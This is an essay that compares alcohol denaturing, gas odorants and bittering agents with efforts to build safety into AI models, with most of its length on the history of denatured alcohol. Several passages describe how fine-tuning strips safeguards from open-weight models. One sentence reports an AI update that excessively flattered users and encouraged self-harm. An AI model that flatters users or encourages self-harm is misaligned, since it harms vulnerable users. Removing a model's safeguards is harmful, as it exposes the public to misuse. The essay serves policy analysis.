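# Denatured alcohol, gas odorants and bittering agents as precedents for building safety into AI models

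## What it means to alter a good against misuse

A dual-use good is a product or a body of knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. Manufacturers alter some of these goods before sale to make misuse or accidents less likely. Producers of industrial alcohol mix in chemicals that make it unfit to drink. Gas companies give natural gas a strong smell, and some makers of antifreeze add a very bitter substance so that children and animals spit it out. AI developers have begun to try something comparable with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They train a model so that it never acquires certain hazardous knowledge, or try to remove that knowledge afterwards.

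In each of these cases, neither the seller nor the state can watch every buyer, so somebody changes the product itself. Simmonds explained the reasoning for alcohol in *Alcohol, Its Production, Properties, Chemistry, And Industrial Applications*. Most countries tax drinkable alcohol heavily, but Simmonds doubted that any would want to tax the same liquid when a factory uses it to dissolve resins for varnish, extract drugs or provide heat and light. An inspector could in principle follow each barrel to its destination, but it is far easier to add "nauseous substances" to the barrel and exempt the spoiled alcohol from the tax. Legitimate users, the people who want a good for the purpose the rules allow, still get a working solvent.

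Altering the good also reduces how much anyone needs to know about the buyer. In the United States, the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB) lets people use completely denatured alcohol without a permit because, according to TTB's *Denatured Alcohol*, there is less risk that someone will extract the pure alcohol and divert it for drinking. TTB places tighter controls on specially denatured alcohol, which producers alter more lightly for particular trades.

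The seller knows even less about the buyer when the product is a language model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that whether a model should answer a borderline request depends on who is asking and why. A question about how a virus enters human cells reads the same whether it comes from a medical student or someone planning an attack. Unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a finished model, avoids the need to tell them apart, but it takes the knowledge away from the medical student too.

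In *Designing out Crime from Products and Systems*, the criminologists Clarke and Newman observe that ordinary products can supply the means or the temptation to commit a crime. They trace attempts to change such products to prevent crime back to at least the end of the 17th century, when mints began to mill the edges of silver coins to stop people from clipping off metal to make new ones. Manufacturers have since modified hundreds of products for similar reasons.

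### Three things an alteration can do

An alteration can make the harmful use unpleasant or dangerous, make a danger noticeable, or leave the harmful ability out of the product altogether.

Denaturants and bittering agents make a product unpleasant to drink without making it less harmful. Denatured alcohol would still intoxicate anyone who managed to keep it down, and antifreeze containing denatonium benzoate, the usual bittering agent, is just as poisonous as antifreeze without it. A bitter taste does no further harm to someone who ignores it, but some denaturants are themselves toxic. Wood naphtha, one of the chief denaturants that Simmonds lists, is crude methyl alcohol, which can blind or kill. A government that requires a poisonous denaturant accepts that some people will drink the alcohol anyway and be harmed more than they would have been by untreated alcohol.

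Gas odorants mainly guard against accidents, not misuse. Natural gas has almost no smell, so a leak can fill a room before anyone notices. The odorant leaves the gas just as flammable and does not stop someone who wants to cause an explosion. It gives people nearby a chance to leave and call for help, if they can smell it and know what the smell means. Odorants are therefore a poor precedent for deterring bad actors, though a better one for keeping a warning system working.

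Leaving the ability out is the most thorough option where it is possible. Clarke and Newman give the example of public telephones that take only prepaid cards, which few thieves looking for cash will break into. This is impossible with alcohol, because the same molecule dissolves varnish and intoxicates. AI developers, however, can keep hazardous text out of the training data. Anthropic also found that confining a subject such as virology to its own module of a model, and then deleting the module, removed the ability about as well as never training on the material. But some subjects may be more like alcohol. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list as an open question whether developers can filter out abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

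One additive can also serve several purposes. Thieves steal anhydrous ammonia, a farm fertilizer, to make methamphetamine. *GloTell* (2005) describes an additive of the same name that is meant to stain exposed surfaces pink, which reveals leaks and marks people who have handled the ammonia, and to lower the quality of the drug. These aims don't establish whether thefts fell.

### Error, temptation and determination

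Some of the people an alteration has to stop mean no harm. The bittering agent in antifreeze, for example, has to stop a toddler who finds an open bottle. Similarly, a company may train an existing AI model further for an ordinary business purpose and weaken its safeguards without noticing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that harmless and commonly used datasets have had this effect.

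Some people would misuse a good if it were easy but won't go to much trouble to do it. Experience with car theft suggests that altering the product works fairly well against them. Since 1998 the European Union has required all new cars to have electronic immobilizers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. In a chapter of Clarke and Newman's book, Gloria Laycock and Barry Webb concluded that immobilizers had reduced theft, but probably more by stopping opportunists who take a car for a while than by stopping people who steal cars for profit. They saw signs that professional thieves had found ways around the device. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a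 concern.

An alteration can usually do no more than hinder a determined person who has money and skill. Clarke and Newman expect anyone who modifies products against crime to be in a perpetual "arms race" with offenders. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any AI model with enough further training on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. The difficulty depends partly on the model's size. The largest downloadable models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of people removing safeguards from frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

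An alteration that stops only unskilled people protects less than it seems to, because skilled people can undo it and supply them. A bootlegger who removes the denaturant from a barrel of alcohol has one barrel to sell and must repeat the work for the next. A model with its safeguards removed is a file that can be copied, and Tse and colleagues warn that a single modification can reach a large number of users. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable safeguards, so someone tempted to misuse a model needs only enough skill to find the right file.

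Companies can sometimes stop even determined offenders. US cell phone companies virtually eliminated "cloning", the copying of a customer's phone identity to make calls at someone else's expense, which had cost them more than $800 million in 1995. Clarke and Newman recount that other kinds of phone fraud rose only modestly afterwards. But the companies did this by making extensive changes to software systems that they ran themselves. A developer cannot make such changes to copies of a model that the public has already downloaded.

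### Language models and open weights

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developers build a large network of simple calculating units instead of writing out the rules it follows, and training sets the strength of each connection between the units. Each strength is a number called a weight, and the weights make up most of what engineers call the model's parameters. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

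Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and they put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. What the model learns about chemistry or cooking is spread across the weights, so a developer can't delete it from one place. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is one reason to filter the data beforehand.

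Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might use it to make a general model better at reading X-rays, and developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights as the original training but costs a small fraction as much. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one strong model, DeepSeek-V3. The low cost that helps a developer add a safeguard may also let someone else remove it.

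Whether outsiders get the chance depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send their requests there, so it can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

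A model of this second kind is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Users can run it without any filters the developer supplied. Hosting sites can take the file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but copies on private machines remain. A company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, and Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the whole problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), written after the company had published two open-weight models of its own, accepts that bad actors can use public weights and that release is irreversible.

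Companies still publish weights, partly because legitimate users gain a great deal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. These users are like the varnish maker who needs cheap alcohol, and a safeguard that makes a model work less well harms them too. They also have to trust developers about a good deal, because none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check what a developer filtered out.

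Keeping the strongest models closed only delays public access to their abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. If these gaps persist, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available in open-weight models within months, unless someone alters those models to prevent it.

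### Six questions for every case

Alcohol, fuel gas, antifreeze and language models have little in common as objects. Comparing them is only useful if the same questions apply to each:

- Which harm should the alteration reduce?
- How did people choose the additive or method?
- Who enforces its use?
- Who pays for it, including in lost quality or convenience?
- How do people circumvent it, at what cost, how often and with what consequences?
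- What evidence shows that it works?

Choosing an additive is difficult because it has to ruin one use of the product without spoiling the others. It also has to stay in the product. TTB expects the denaturants in completely denatured alcohol to be almost impossible to separate from the alcohol.

Most of the modified products that Clarke and Newman surveyed were business products, such as parking meters and credit cards, whose owners were losing money to crime. Where the harm fell on other people, manufacturers resisted changes, especially if they were costly, inconvenient or of unproven value. Carmakers, for example, resisted calls for better locks and alarms for years. Governments have mostly reacted to particular scandals, as when the United States mandated tamper-proof packaging after someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in Chicago in 1982. They have seldom offered subsidies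 or tax exemptions to firms that make changes. The tax exemption for denatured alcohol is unusual because it gives buyers a reason to want the altered version.

Good evidence is the hardest of the six to obtain. Clarke and Newman found that researchers had evaluated relatively few product changes. Most published evaluations were positive, some spectacularly so, but successes may be more likely to be published. It is also easy to measure the wrong thing. A laboratory can show that children dislike a bitter liquid without showing that fewer children are poisoned. Similarly, a developer can show that a model fails a virology test without showing that anyone has abandoned an attack. For open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues identify how well technical safeguards work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

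## Denatured alcohol: formulas, permits and the tax exemption

Denatured alcohol began as a way to protect tax revenue. In the early 1850s British manufacturers had to buy alcohol at a price that included the duty on drink, and Simmonds writes that this was seriously interfering with trade. Some firms used inferior substitutes, while others had no substitute and struggled to compete with manufacturers on the Continent, where the duty was low or, as in France, industrial users paid no duty on pure alcohol. The British government wanted to know whether it could relieve these firms without losing revenue from drink. Its concern was revenue rather than public health, which helps to explain why officials accepted an additive as poisonous as wood naphtha.

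### How Britain chose wood naphtha

In 1853 the patentee of a lubricant meant to replace sperm whale oil asked the Treasury for duty-free alcohol to make it. George Phillips, the head of the Inland Revenue's laboratory, oversaw a long series of experiments to find out whether the government could safely grant such requests. The experiments led to a proposal to add crude wood naphtha, which is distilled from wood, to the alcohol. Three well-known chemists, Professors Graham, Hofmann and Redwood, examined the proposal and reported that alcohol containing 10 percent wood naphtha could go untaxed without serious harm to the revenue from drink. Parliament legalized the mixture in 1855 under the name "methylated spirits".

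Wood naphtha was a suitable denaturant because it is mostly methyl alcohol. Simmonds notes that for the great majority of industrial uses, methyl alcohol is just as serviceable as ethyl alcohol, the kind people drink. In the weaker mixture that Britain adopted later, everything other than the two alcohols and water came to only about 0.6 percent, which a varnish maker would hardly notice.

Parliament evidently worried that people would purify the naphtha. The *Spirits Act, 1880* treated a liquid containing methyl alcohol as unfinished drinking spirit, and charged duty on it, if anyone purified it enough to remove even part of its flavor or smell. Anyone who made the additive less effective in this way lost the tax exemption.

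Besides requiring the additive, officials controlled who made the mixture and how. Only distillers, rectifiers and licensed "methylators" could make it. Simmonds explains that revenue officers checked the strength and quantity of the spirit when it arrived from the warehouse and watched it run into the mixing vats. The makers added one part of approved naphtha to every nine parts of spirit, and the officers' checks ended only after a second measurement.

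The first evidence on how well this worked came from users. In 1856 HMSO published *Reports on the successful application of methylated spirit*, which contained the three professors' report and accounts from manufacturers and scientists who had tried the new spirit. These users could judge whether the additive spoiled their varnish, but they could not measure how much of the spirit ended up in gin.

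Simmonds also credits the 1855 Act with reducing illegal distilling, mainly through the tax exemption rather than the additive. Illegal distillers had been selling much of their output to varnish makers and other manufacturers, who stopped buying from them once they could get untaxed alcohol legally. But Simmonds gives no figures from before and after the Act, and illegal distilling had not disappeared by 1914, when officers made 1,016 detections and seizures of illegal distilling equipment and materials in Ireland.

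Over the next fifty years Parliament divided methylated spirits into several grades. Until 1861 only manufacturers could use the spirit duty-free. From then until 1891 anyone could use it for anything except drink or medicine, although large users had to buy directly from a methylator and accept supervision. In 1891 Parliament reserved the ordinary spirit for manufacturers and gave households a more unpleasant "mineralised" version, which also contained a little petroleum naphtha. In 1906 it halved the wood naphtha in the manufacturers' version to 5 percent, which made the spirit cheaper and purer, but kept the household version at 10 percent.

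A third option became available in 1902. If a manufacturer could prove that methylated spirit was "unsuitable or detrimental", the revenue commissioners could allow a different denaturant or, as a last resort, pure alcohol. Firms that made aniline dyes could denature their alcohol with aniline, which they were going to add anyway. Makers of fulminate explosives used bone oil simply because nobody would drink it. In 1913–14 manufacturers received 783,379 British proof gallons of pure spirit under this rule, according to official figures that Simmonds reproduces.

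### The American Act of 1906

The United States exempted denatured alcohol from tax half a century after Britain did. The U.S. Congress's *An Act For the withdrawal from bond, tax free, of domestic alcohol* (1906) let distillers supply untaxed alcohol for industry, fuel, light and power from January 1, 1907. They first had to add methyl alcohol or another approved material that suited the intended use but destroyed the alcohol's "character as a beverage".

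Congress required other controls besides the additive. The mixing had to take place in a special bonded warehouse, where goods stay under government supervision until someone pays the tax or qualifies for an exemption, and a government officer had to be present. Anyone who supplied, handled or used the alcohol had to keep whatever records the Commissioner of Internal Revenue required, show them to inspectors at any time, and post a bond if the Commissioner asked for one. A person who recovered drinkable alcohol from the mixture, or tried to, faced a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. They also forfeited the property they used in the business, including the building and the land under it. Congress set aside $250,000 to start the system, including money for chemists, inspectors, locks, seals and gauges.

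Simmonds lists two early formulas for completely denatured alcohol. The first added 10 gallons of wood spirit and half a gallon of benzine, a petroleum solvent, to every 100 gallons of alcohol. The second needed only 2 gallons of wood spirit because it also contained half a gallon of strong-smelling pyridine bases. The formulas for specially denatured alcohol varied by trade. Celluloid makers could use alcohol mixed with camphor, an ingredient of celluloid, and photographers' suppliers could use alcohol mixed with ether and cadmium iodide. Watchmakers' alcohol contained potassium cyanide.

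The tobacco industry's formula shows how well an additive can fit one trade. Harris Sawyer, the chemist of a Boston rum distillery, described it to a Senate committee soon after the Act passed, in testimony included in Boston Apothecary's *Harris Eastman Sawyer, Frederick Felton, and the Free Alcohol Law*. The denaturant was nicotine with two dyes. The nicotine would make a drinker "good and sick" and the color warned people not to drink it, but neither mattered in tobacco, which already contains nicotine. Denaturing a gallon of strong alcohol this way cost about 1 cent. One senator called it the cheapest denaturant he had heard of and asked why everybody couldn't use it, and the chairman replied that he supposed they could not put nicotine into everything.

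Sawyer had come to complain about another rule, which let distillers denature alcohol only if it was at least 180 proof (90 percent alcohol). Distilling rum to that strength removed waxy and fruity substances that kept tobacco moist and made it smoke sweeter, so tobacco companies had to choose between the tax exemption and the established taste of their brands. Sawyer argued that the rule did nothing to prevent fraud, because a factory could add water to the stronger alcohol as soon as it arrived. The distillery stood to gain from a lower limit, but his argument seems sound. US rules now let distillers denature rum at 150 proof, the limit Sawyer asked for.

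### Why no additive does everything

A good denaturant should repel drinkers, be hard to separate from the alcohol, be easy for a laboratory to detect, leave the industrial product unharmed and cost little. Official criteria are similar. *JRC shortlists denaturants to combat alcohol fraud* (2011), a release from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists difficulty of removal, ease of detection and reasonable cost among the criteria the centre's scientists used. *Reclassification of Specially Denatured Spirits and Completely Denatured Alcohol Formulas* (2016) explains that TTB considers whether a denaturant makes the spirit unfit to drink, protects the tax revenue and suits the intended use.

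Producers can meet some of these demands by mixing several substances. The common EU formula contains three, each with a separate purpose according to the European Commission's *Denatured Alcohol*. Methyl ethyl ketone provides the smell and denatonium benzoate the bitter taste. Isopropyl alcohol is mainly a chemical marker, so that a customs laboratory can recognize industrial alcohol in a bottle of vodka even if someone has removed or masked the smell and taste.

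But a mixture can't both deter drinkers and suit every product. *Study on Council Directive 92/83/EEC on the structures of excise duty* (Grassi, Kuehnemund, Luchetta and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Commission, points out that perfume makers cannot use alcohol that stinks and toothpaste makers cannot use alcohol that tastes foul. These products need milder additives, which are usually easier for drinkers to tolerate or remove. By 2011, EU countries were using more than 100 denaturants. The JRC hoped to replace them with a shortlist, but even that had separate recipes for solvents, cosmetics, biofuels and printing inks.

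Fuel alcohol is easy to denature without reducing its quality, because refiners add a little gasoline and then blend the alcohol with much more gasoline anyway. Grassi and colleagues estimate that most of the 5.5 billion litres of fuel alcohol the EU uses each year is denatured this way. Other trades also use product ingredients as denaturants, on a smaller scale. France lets some perfume makers use the essential oils from their own recipes, and US officials have approved peppermint oil and imitation lavender oil as substitute denaturants.

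Governments deal with the other cases by supervising buyers more closely when the additive protects less. This is why there are two tiers, in which anyone can buy completely denatured alcohol but only buyers with permission can get the milder, specially denatured kind. Officials in EU countries with flexible rules on formulas likewise told Grassi and colleagues that strict control of production makes up for the weaker additive.

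Most manufacturers need the milder kind. Grassi and colleagues estimate that 84 percent of the roughly 800 million litres of denatured industrial alcohol the EU uses each year is specially denatured, or "partially denatured" in EU terms. The share depends on rules as well as chemistry. It is above 90 percent in western Europe but only about 35 percent in the newer, mostly eastern member states, and they attribute the lower share to stricter rules on the milder grades.

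### The rules today

| | Anyone may buy | Only approved users may buy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Completely denatured alcohol, in five formulas, one of them only for fuel | Specially denatured alcohol, for listed uses |
| United Kingdom | Completely denatured alcohol, in one standard formula | Industrial denatured alcohol and 12 trade-specific formulas |
| European Union | Completely denatured alcohol, mostly in a common formula | Partially denatured alcohol, in several hundred national formulas |

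The US recipes are in *Formulas for Denatured Alcohol and Rum* (1983), part 21 of title 27 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government has amended many times since. Among the completely denatured formulas, Formula 35 adds almost 30 gallons of ethyl acetate, a common solvent, to every 100 gallons of alcohol. Such a large dose isn't necessary if the additive is hard to remove. Formula 12-A needs only 5 gallons of toluene or heptane, and TTB moved it to the unrestricted tier in 2016 because these are very difficult to separate from the alcohol.

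Each specially denatured formula has a numbered list of permitted uses. Formula 1 contains 4 gallons of methyl alcohol per 100 gallons, plus either an eighth of an ounce of denatonium benzoate or a gallon of one of three other chemicals. Manufacturers may use it in dozens of products, including shampoo, explosives, embalming fluid, brake fluid and rocket fuel. Formula 2-B contains only half a gallon of a solvent such as toluene per 100 gallons, so the user normally has to keep the alcohol inside a closed and continuous system.

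Part 20 of the same title covers the people who handle the alcohol. Anyone who deals in or uses specially denatured alcohol needs a TTB permit and must keep records and invoices, and users must file an annual report. TTB must approve every product made with it before production starts, unless the product follows a recipe TTB has already published. Users of completely denatured alcohol need a permit only if they want to recover the alcohol for reuse, and must keep records only if TTB asks.

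Britain replaced methylated spirits with three classes of denatured alcohol on July 1, 2005. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), says in *The Denatured Alcohol System* that the classes changed largely in name only. Mineralised methylated spirit became completely denatured alcohol, and industrial methylated spirit became industrial denatured alcohol. The third class, trade-specific denatured alcohol, covers formulas for particular trades.

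HMRC's *Production, distribution and use of denatured alcohol*, last updated in November 2025, shows how much of the Victorian scheme survives. Industrial denatured alcohol still contains 5 percent wood naphtha, although natural wood naphtha is now so scarce that producers can use an approved imitation. A firm that wants a trade-specific formula for a new purpose must explain why the standard grades would be "unsuitable or detrimental", the wording used in 1902. If it wants an entirely new formula, it must also show that the formula would protect the revenue about as well as the existing ones. Hardware shops sell completely denatured alcohol, and people can buy as much as they like.

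Each EU country had its own formulas for completely denatured alcohol. A member state has to accept alcohol that another member state has denatured using its own approved formula, so a weak formula in one country can enable fraud in another. Officials also thought that the number of formulas made the system harder to administer. In 2008 they set up a group to find a common formula.

The group's first formula called for 3 litres of methyl ethyl ketone, 3 litres of isopropyl alcohol and 1 gram of denatonium benzoate in every 100 litres of alcohol. The Commission adopted it in 2013, but most countries kept their national formulas alongside it. Grassi and colleagues report that few producers used the new formula because of its cost and doubts about the supply of methyl ethyl ketone. The group then cut both liquids to 1 litre each. By August 2017, 23 of the 28 member states were using this cheaper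 version, and most had given up their national formulas.

Britain and the Czech Republic kept the stronger mixture because they feared that offenders could mask the weaker smell. Tests by the JRC suggested that the amount of smelling agent mattered little, since people could remove it fairly easily at either strength. The marker, however, was very difficult or costly to remove even at the lower dose, and neither the German nor the Hungarian formula, two of the most widely used before 2017, had contained it. On this evidence, the EU gave up little by weakening the mixture. Britain still keeps to the stronger one, and since 2021 importers have had to pay the full duty on spirits when they bring in alcohol to Great Britain that meets only an EU formula.

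### What legitimate users pay

The additives are cheap. Grassi and colleagues put the cost of the common EU formula at about €0.02 to €0.05 per litre of alcohol, while even the most expensive industrial alcohol usually costs less than €1 a litre. Permits, paperwork and having to use an additive that doesn't suit the product cost more.

In Poland, users of specially denatured alcohol commonly employ one person full-time to comply with the rules. Polish cosmetics companies often avoid this by using completely denatured alcohol, some of it from Hungary, although they told Grassi and colleagues that this alcohol was less than ideal. French perfume makers have a wider choice of methods, so they can produce some fine fragrances better or more cheaply. The Czech government requires a financial guarantee of a little over €10 for each litre of alcohol, which equals the duty it would lose if the alcohol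 were diverted. Large firms told the researchers they could tolerate such rules. Smaller firms tended to buy from a domestic supplier to avoid handling the complications of foreign trade themselves.

In Britain, a school or university can buy up to 5 litres of the restricted grades a year without authorization, and HMRC doesn't normally ask anyone for a financial guarantee. Producers and distributors must account closely for their stock. If more than 2 percent of a firm's denatured alcohol is missing, the firm owes duty on the missing alcohol.

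American manufacturers sent TTB 1,163 applications for approval of individual product recipes in the 2015 fiscal year. TTB concluded that it didn't need to review many of them. In 15 of the specially denatured formulas, the alcohol would be difficult to separate from the finished product, so TTB proposed a general recipe that any permit holder could follow without applying for approval. It also proposed deleting 16 formulas that nobody appeared to be using.

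An additive can itself be harmful, though suspected harms are not always confirmed. In 2016, TTB removed from its formulas the denaturant benzene, which the US Environmental Protection Agency lists as a hazardous air pollutant. One maker of screen wash and antifreeze worried that isopropyl alcohol might damage polycarbonate car parts over time, but 2015 tests on screen wash containing the original, stronger EU mixture found no harm to components.

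Sudden demand for hand sanitizer tested the British system in 2020. Sanitizer is mostly alcohol, and many firms that could make it had no authorization to use the right grade. To help producers, HMRC temporarily changed its rules on the use and supply of denatured alcohol and duty-free spirits. It also extended its definition of medical use, which qualifies for duty-free spirits, to cover sanitizer for hospitals and care homes. HMRC had withdrawn the temporary guidance by May 2022, according to the list of changes in *Excise Notice 47* (2012). Because the system relied heavily on permits to prevent diversion, officials could relax it within weeks and tighten it again later, but they could not have changed the additive in alcohol already in shops.

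### What a diverted gallon is worth

The reward for diverting industrial alcohol in the United States is easy to work out. The government taxes spirits by the proof gallon, which is one gallon of liquid at 100 proof. Proof is twice the percentage of alcohol, so 100 proof means 50 percent. A gallon of 190-proof alcohol, which is 95 percent pure, therefore counts as 1.9 proof gallons. The general tax rate in TTB's *CBMA Resources* is $13.50 per proof gallon:

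1.9 × $13.50 = $25.65

Grassi and colleagues report that the most expensive grade of industrial alcohol sold wholesale in Europe for about $0.70 to $1.10 a litre between 2008 and 2015, or roughly $2.65 to $4.15 a US gallon. At those prices, the tax is between six and ten times the price of the alcohol. The tax on a 55-gallon drum is about $1,400.

This figure is an upper limit on what a diverter can gain from evading the tax. Diverters have to pay for removing or masking the denaturants, lose some alcohol in the process and usually have to undercut the legal price to find buyers. They also risk prison. They have less room to undercut small legal distillers, because a qualifying distiller pays only $2.70 per proof gallon on the first 100,000 it sells each year, or $5.13 for the same gallon. At the general rate, the tax on a 750-millilitre bottle of 40 percent vodka is about $2.14, so evading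 it would probably save a drinker little, and diversion pays only in bulk.

Higher duties require stronger denaturants. The American rate is about $7 per litre of pure alcohol, and the Czech rate is a little over €10. A denaturant that costs $10 a gallon to defeat would be a good deterrent if the tax were $5 a gallon, but a poor one if it were $25.

### How much people still divert

Some people drink products such as mouthwash and aftershave as they are, and some shops sell them for that purpose. Others remove or mask the denaturants in solvents, firelighters, screen wash or antifreeze and sell the result as spirits. Nobody has reliable figures for either practice. The World Health Organization estimated that 17 percent of the alcohol people drank in Europe in 2010, about 1.9 litres of pure alcohol per person, was missing from official records. But this includes home-made drink, smuggling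 and cross-border shopping, so it is a poor guide to how much industrial alcohol people drink.

The best estimate comes from Poland, where a joint project of the spirits industry and the finance ministry found that people drank about 12 million litres of illegal spirits a year between 2009 and 2011, measured as pure alcohol. About 7 million of those litres began as industrial alcohol. Grassi and colleagues calculate that the state lost just under €95 million a year in duty as a result, or a little under 6 percent of what it collected on spirits. The Polish authorities' later estimates imply a loss of about €50 million, while some in the industry suggest almost €200 million. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, because illegal spirits compete with its own.

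Applying the middle estimate to all 13 newer member states gives a loss of about €170 million a year. According to the study, this figure is based on a single country and indicates only the order of magnitude. Even so, the problem clearly goes beyond a few individuals drinking cleaning fluid. In an earlier evaluation, some governments reported that denatured alcohol accounted for 40 to 80 percent of the spirits duty they lost to fraud.

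Much of this alcohol came from the tier that anyone could buy. Polish officials and companies said most fraud cases before 2017 involved completely denatured alcohol made to foreign formulas, especially the German and Hungarian ones without a chemical marker. Diversion of specially denatured alcohol during manufacturing seemed to be very rare in every country the researchers visited, despite the milder additives. Some offenders avoided the controls by declaring bulk alcohol as a finished product such as screen wash, which can be moved without tracking. The evidence on permits suggests that supervising buyers prevented more diversion than a strong additive did, but it comes largely from people who run or work under the permit systems and may not hear about successful fraud.

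Detection is also expensive when a customs laboratory finds industrial alcohol in a suspicious bottle and does not know which of the hundreds of European formulas it began as. The tests can take several days and cost up to €1,000, sometimes without a clear answer. Such cases are a small minority, and Grassi and colleagues put their cost at about €25,000 a year for a typical national authority. A common formula with a marker makes detection easier because every laboratory can look for the same substances in the same way.

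The amount of fraud also depends on demand for untaxed drink. In Germany, Spain and France, everyone the researchers interviewed agreed that drinking industrial alcohol was almost unheard of. Legal alcohol is cheap there, partly because wine carries no duty, so purifying screen wash to drink isn't worth the trouble. France allows some of the mildest denaturants in Europe and has very little of this fraud, while Poland has strict rules and a good deal of it. The figures measure litres and lost tax, not poisonings, so they can't be used to estimate how many people denaturing has kept from drinking industrial alcohol, or how many it has injured, as it did in the United States during Prohibition.

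## Poisoned industrial alcohol in the United States, 1920 to 1933

Before Prohibition, Americans who wanted a drink could buy one legally, so denaturants only had to stop people from avoiding the tax. In January 1920 a constitutional amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. Congress still wanted factories to have plenty of alcohol, so distillers kept supplying industry under the system Congress had set up in 1906, and the same denaturants now had to help enforce the ban.

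Denaturants were badly suited to enforcing Prohibition. While liquor was legal, bootleggers could charge no more than the price of a taxed bottle, and drinkers who feared bootleg liquor could buy the taxed bottle instead. Prohibition removed that legal alternative, so diverting industrial alcohol became more profitable and drinkers had more reason to take risks.

### From the factory to the bootlegger

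General Lincoln Andrews, the Treasury official in charge of enforcing Prohibition, described the most popular method of diversion to senators in April 1926 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The National Prohibition Law*, 1926). Someone would set up a firm that seemed to need alcohol, such as a maker of tobacco spray, and then sell large quantities of the alcohol to bootleggers. The sham firms also hurt genuine manufacturers by underselling them to keep up appearances.

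Andrews was most suspicious of 30 denaturing plants that had opened away from the distilleries since Prohibition began. He saw no economic need for them and called them "nothing more or less than bootlegging organizations". When his men began to supervise such plants closely, output in the Philadelphia district fell from 1.7 million gallons in January 1926 to 500,000 in February. He did not say how much of the difference had gone to bootleggers, or whether they found another supplier.

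The Treasury estimated that about 60 million gallons a year were diverted. If the entire drop in Philadelphia was bootleg alcohol, that district alone had been losing over 14 million gallons a year, so a very large national total is believable. But 60 million gallons is about 70 percent of the 84 million that industry used in a year at the end of the decade, according to Time's *Spoiled Eggs and Garlic*. These estimates involved much guesswork, because officials had to presume how much alcohol honest firms needed.

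Supervision depended on honest inspectors and cooperative courts. By February 1926 the Prohibition Unit had lost 875 officers for misconduct, 121 of them for extortion, bribery or soliciting money. Andrews had refused to renew 340 permits in New York, but during the hearings he learned that a federal appeals court had ruled that the law did not provide for annual reviews.

Diversion of industrial alcohol had fallen far below its 1926 peak by the end of the decade. The Director of Prohibition estimated it at 9 million proof gallons for the year to June 1930, equivalent to under 5 million gallons of nearly pure alcohol, while a statistician put it at 15 million proof gallons. Diversion fell partly because of better control of permits and partly because bootleggers had found cheaper and more efficient ways to distill their own alcohol.

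### The contest over the formulas

Bootleggers had to renature industrial alcohol, or remove its denaturants, before they could sell it as drink. The science journalist Blum writes in *How the Government Poisoned People During Prohibition* that criminal syndicates hired chemists to do this and paid them much more than the government paid its own. Treasury chemists could make the work harder but not impossible, since a skilled chemist with enough resources could recover alcohol from almost any mixture. Most of the diverted alcohol was specially denatured alcohol, which was easier to renature.

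But the bootleggers often left some of the poison in. Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, said they were "rushed to death" and didn't take enough time over the work, according to the Evening Star's *Alcoholic Poisoning* (1926). The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* reports that 98 percent of 480,000 gallons of bootleg liquor seized in New York in 1926 contained poisonous additives. The article doesn't give the amount of poison in a typical bottle, but bootleggers usually diluted their liquor heavily, so most of those bottles probably wouldn't have killed anyone.

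The Treasury responded with a new formula, which took effect on January 1, 1927. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017) lists a *Chicago Tribune* headline from two days earlier, "Alcohol Gets Double Poison Ration Jan. 1". 1947project's *Death Potion No. 5* (2008) identifies the mixture as Formula No. 5 and also describes it as doubling the poison.

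Officials said that what seems to be the same mixture would nauseate drinkers but not poison them. An undated Associated Press report, apparently from early 1927, put its contents at 4 percent wood alcohol, half a percent kerosene and a little of a third substance. The kerosene replaced pyridine, which officials considered poisonous. One of the original formulas for completely denatured alcohol had contained pyridine and 2 gallons of wood alcohol per 100. Compared with that formula, the new mixture had no pyridine but twice as much wood alcohol, which is also poisonous, so both descriptions have some basis.

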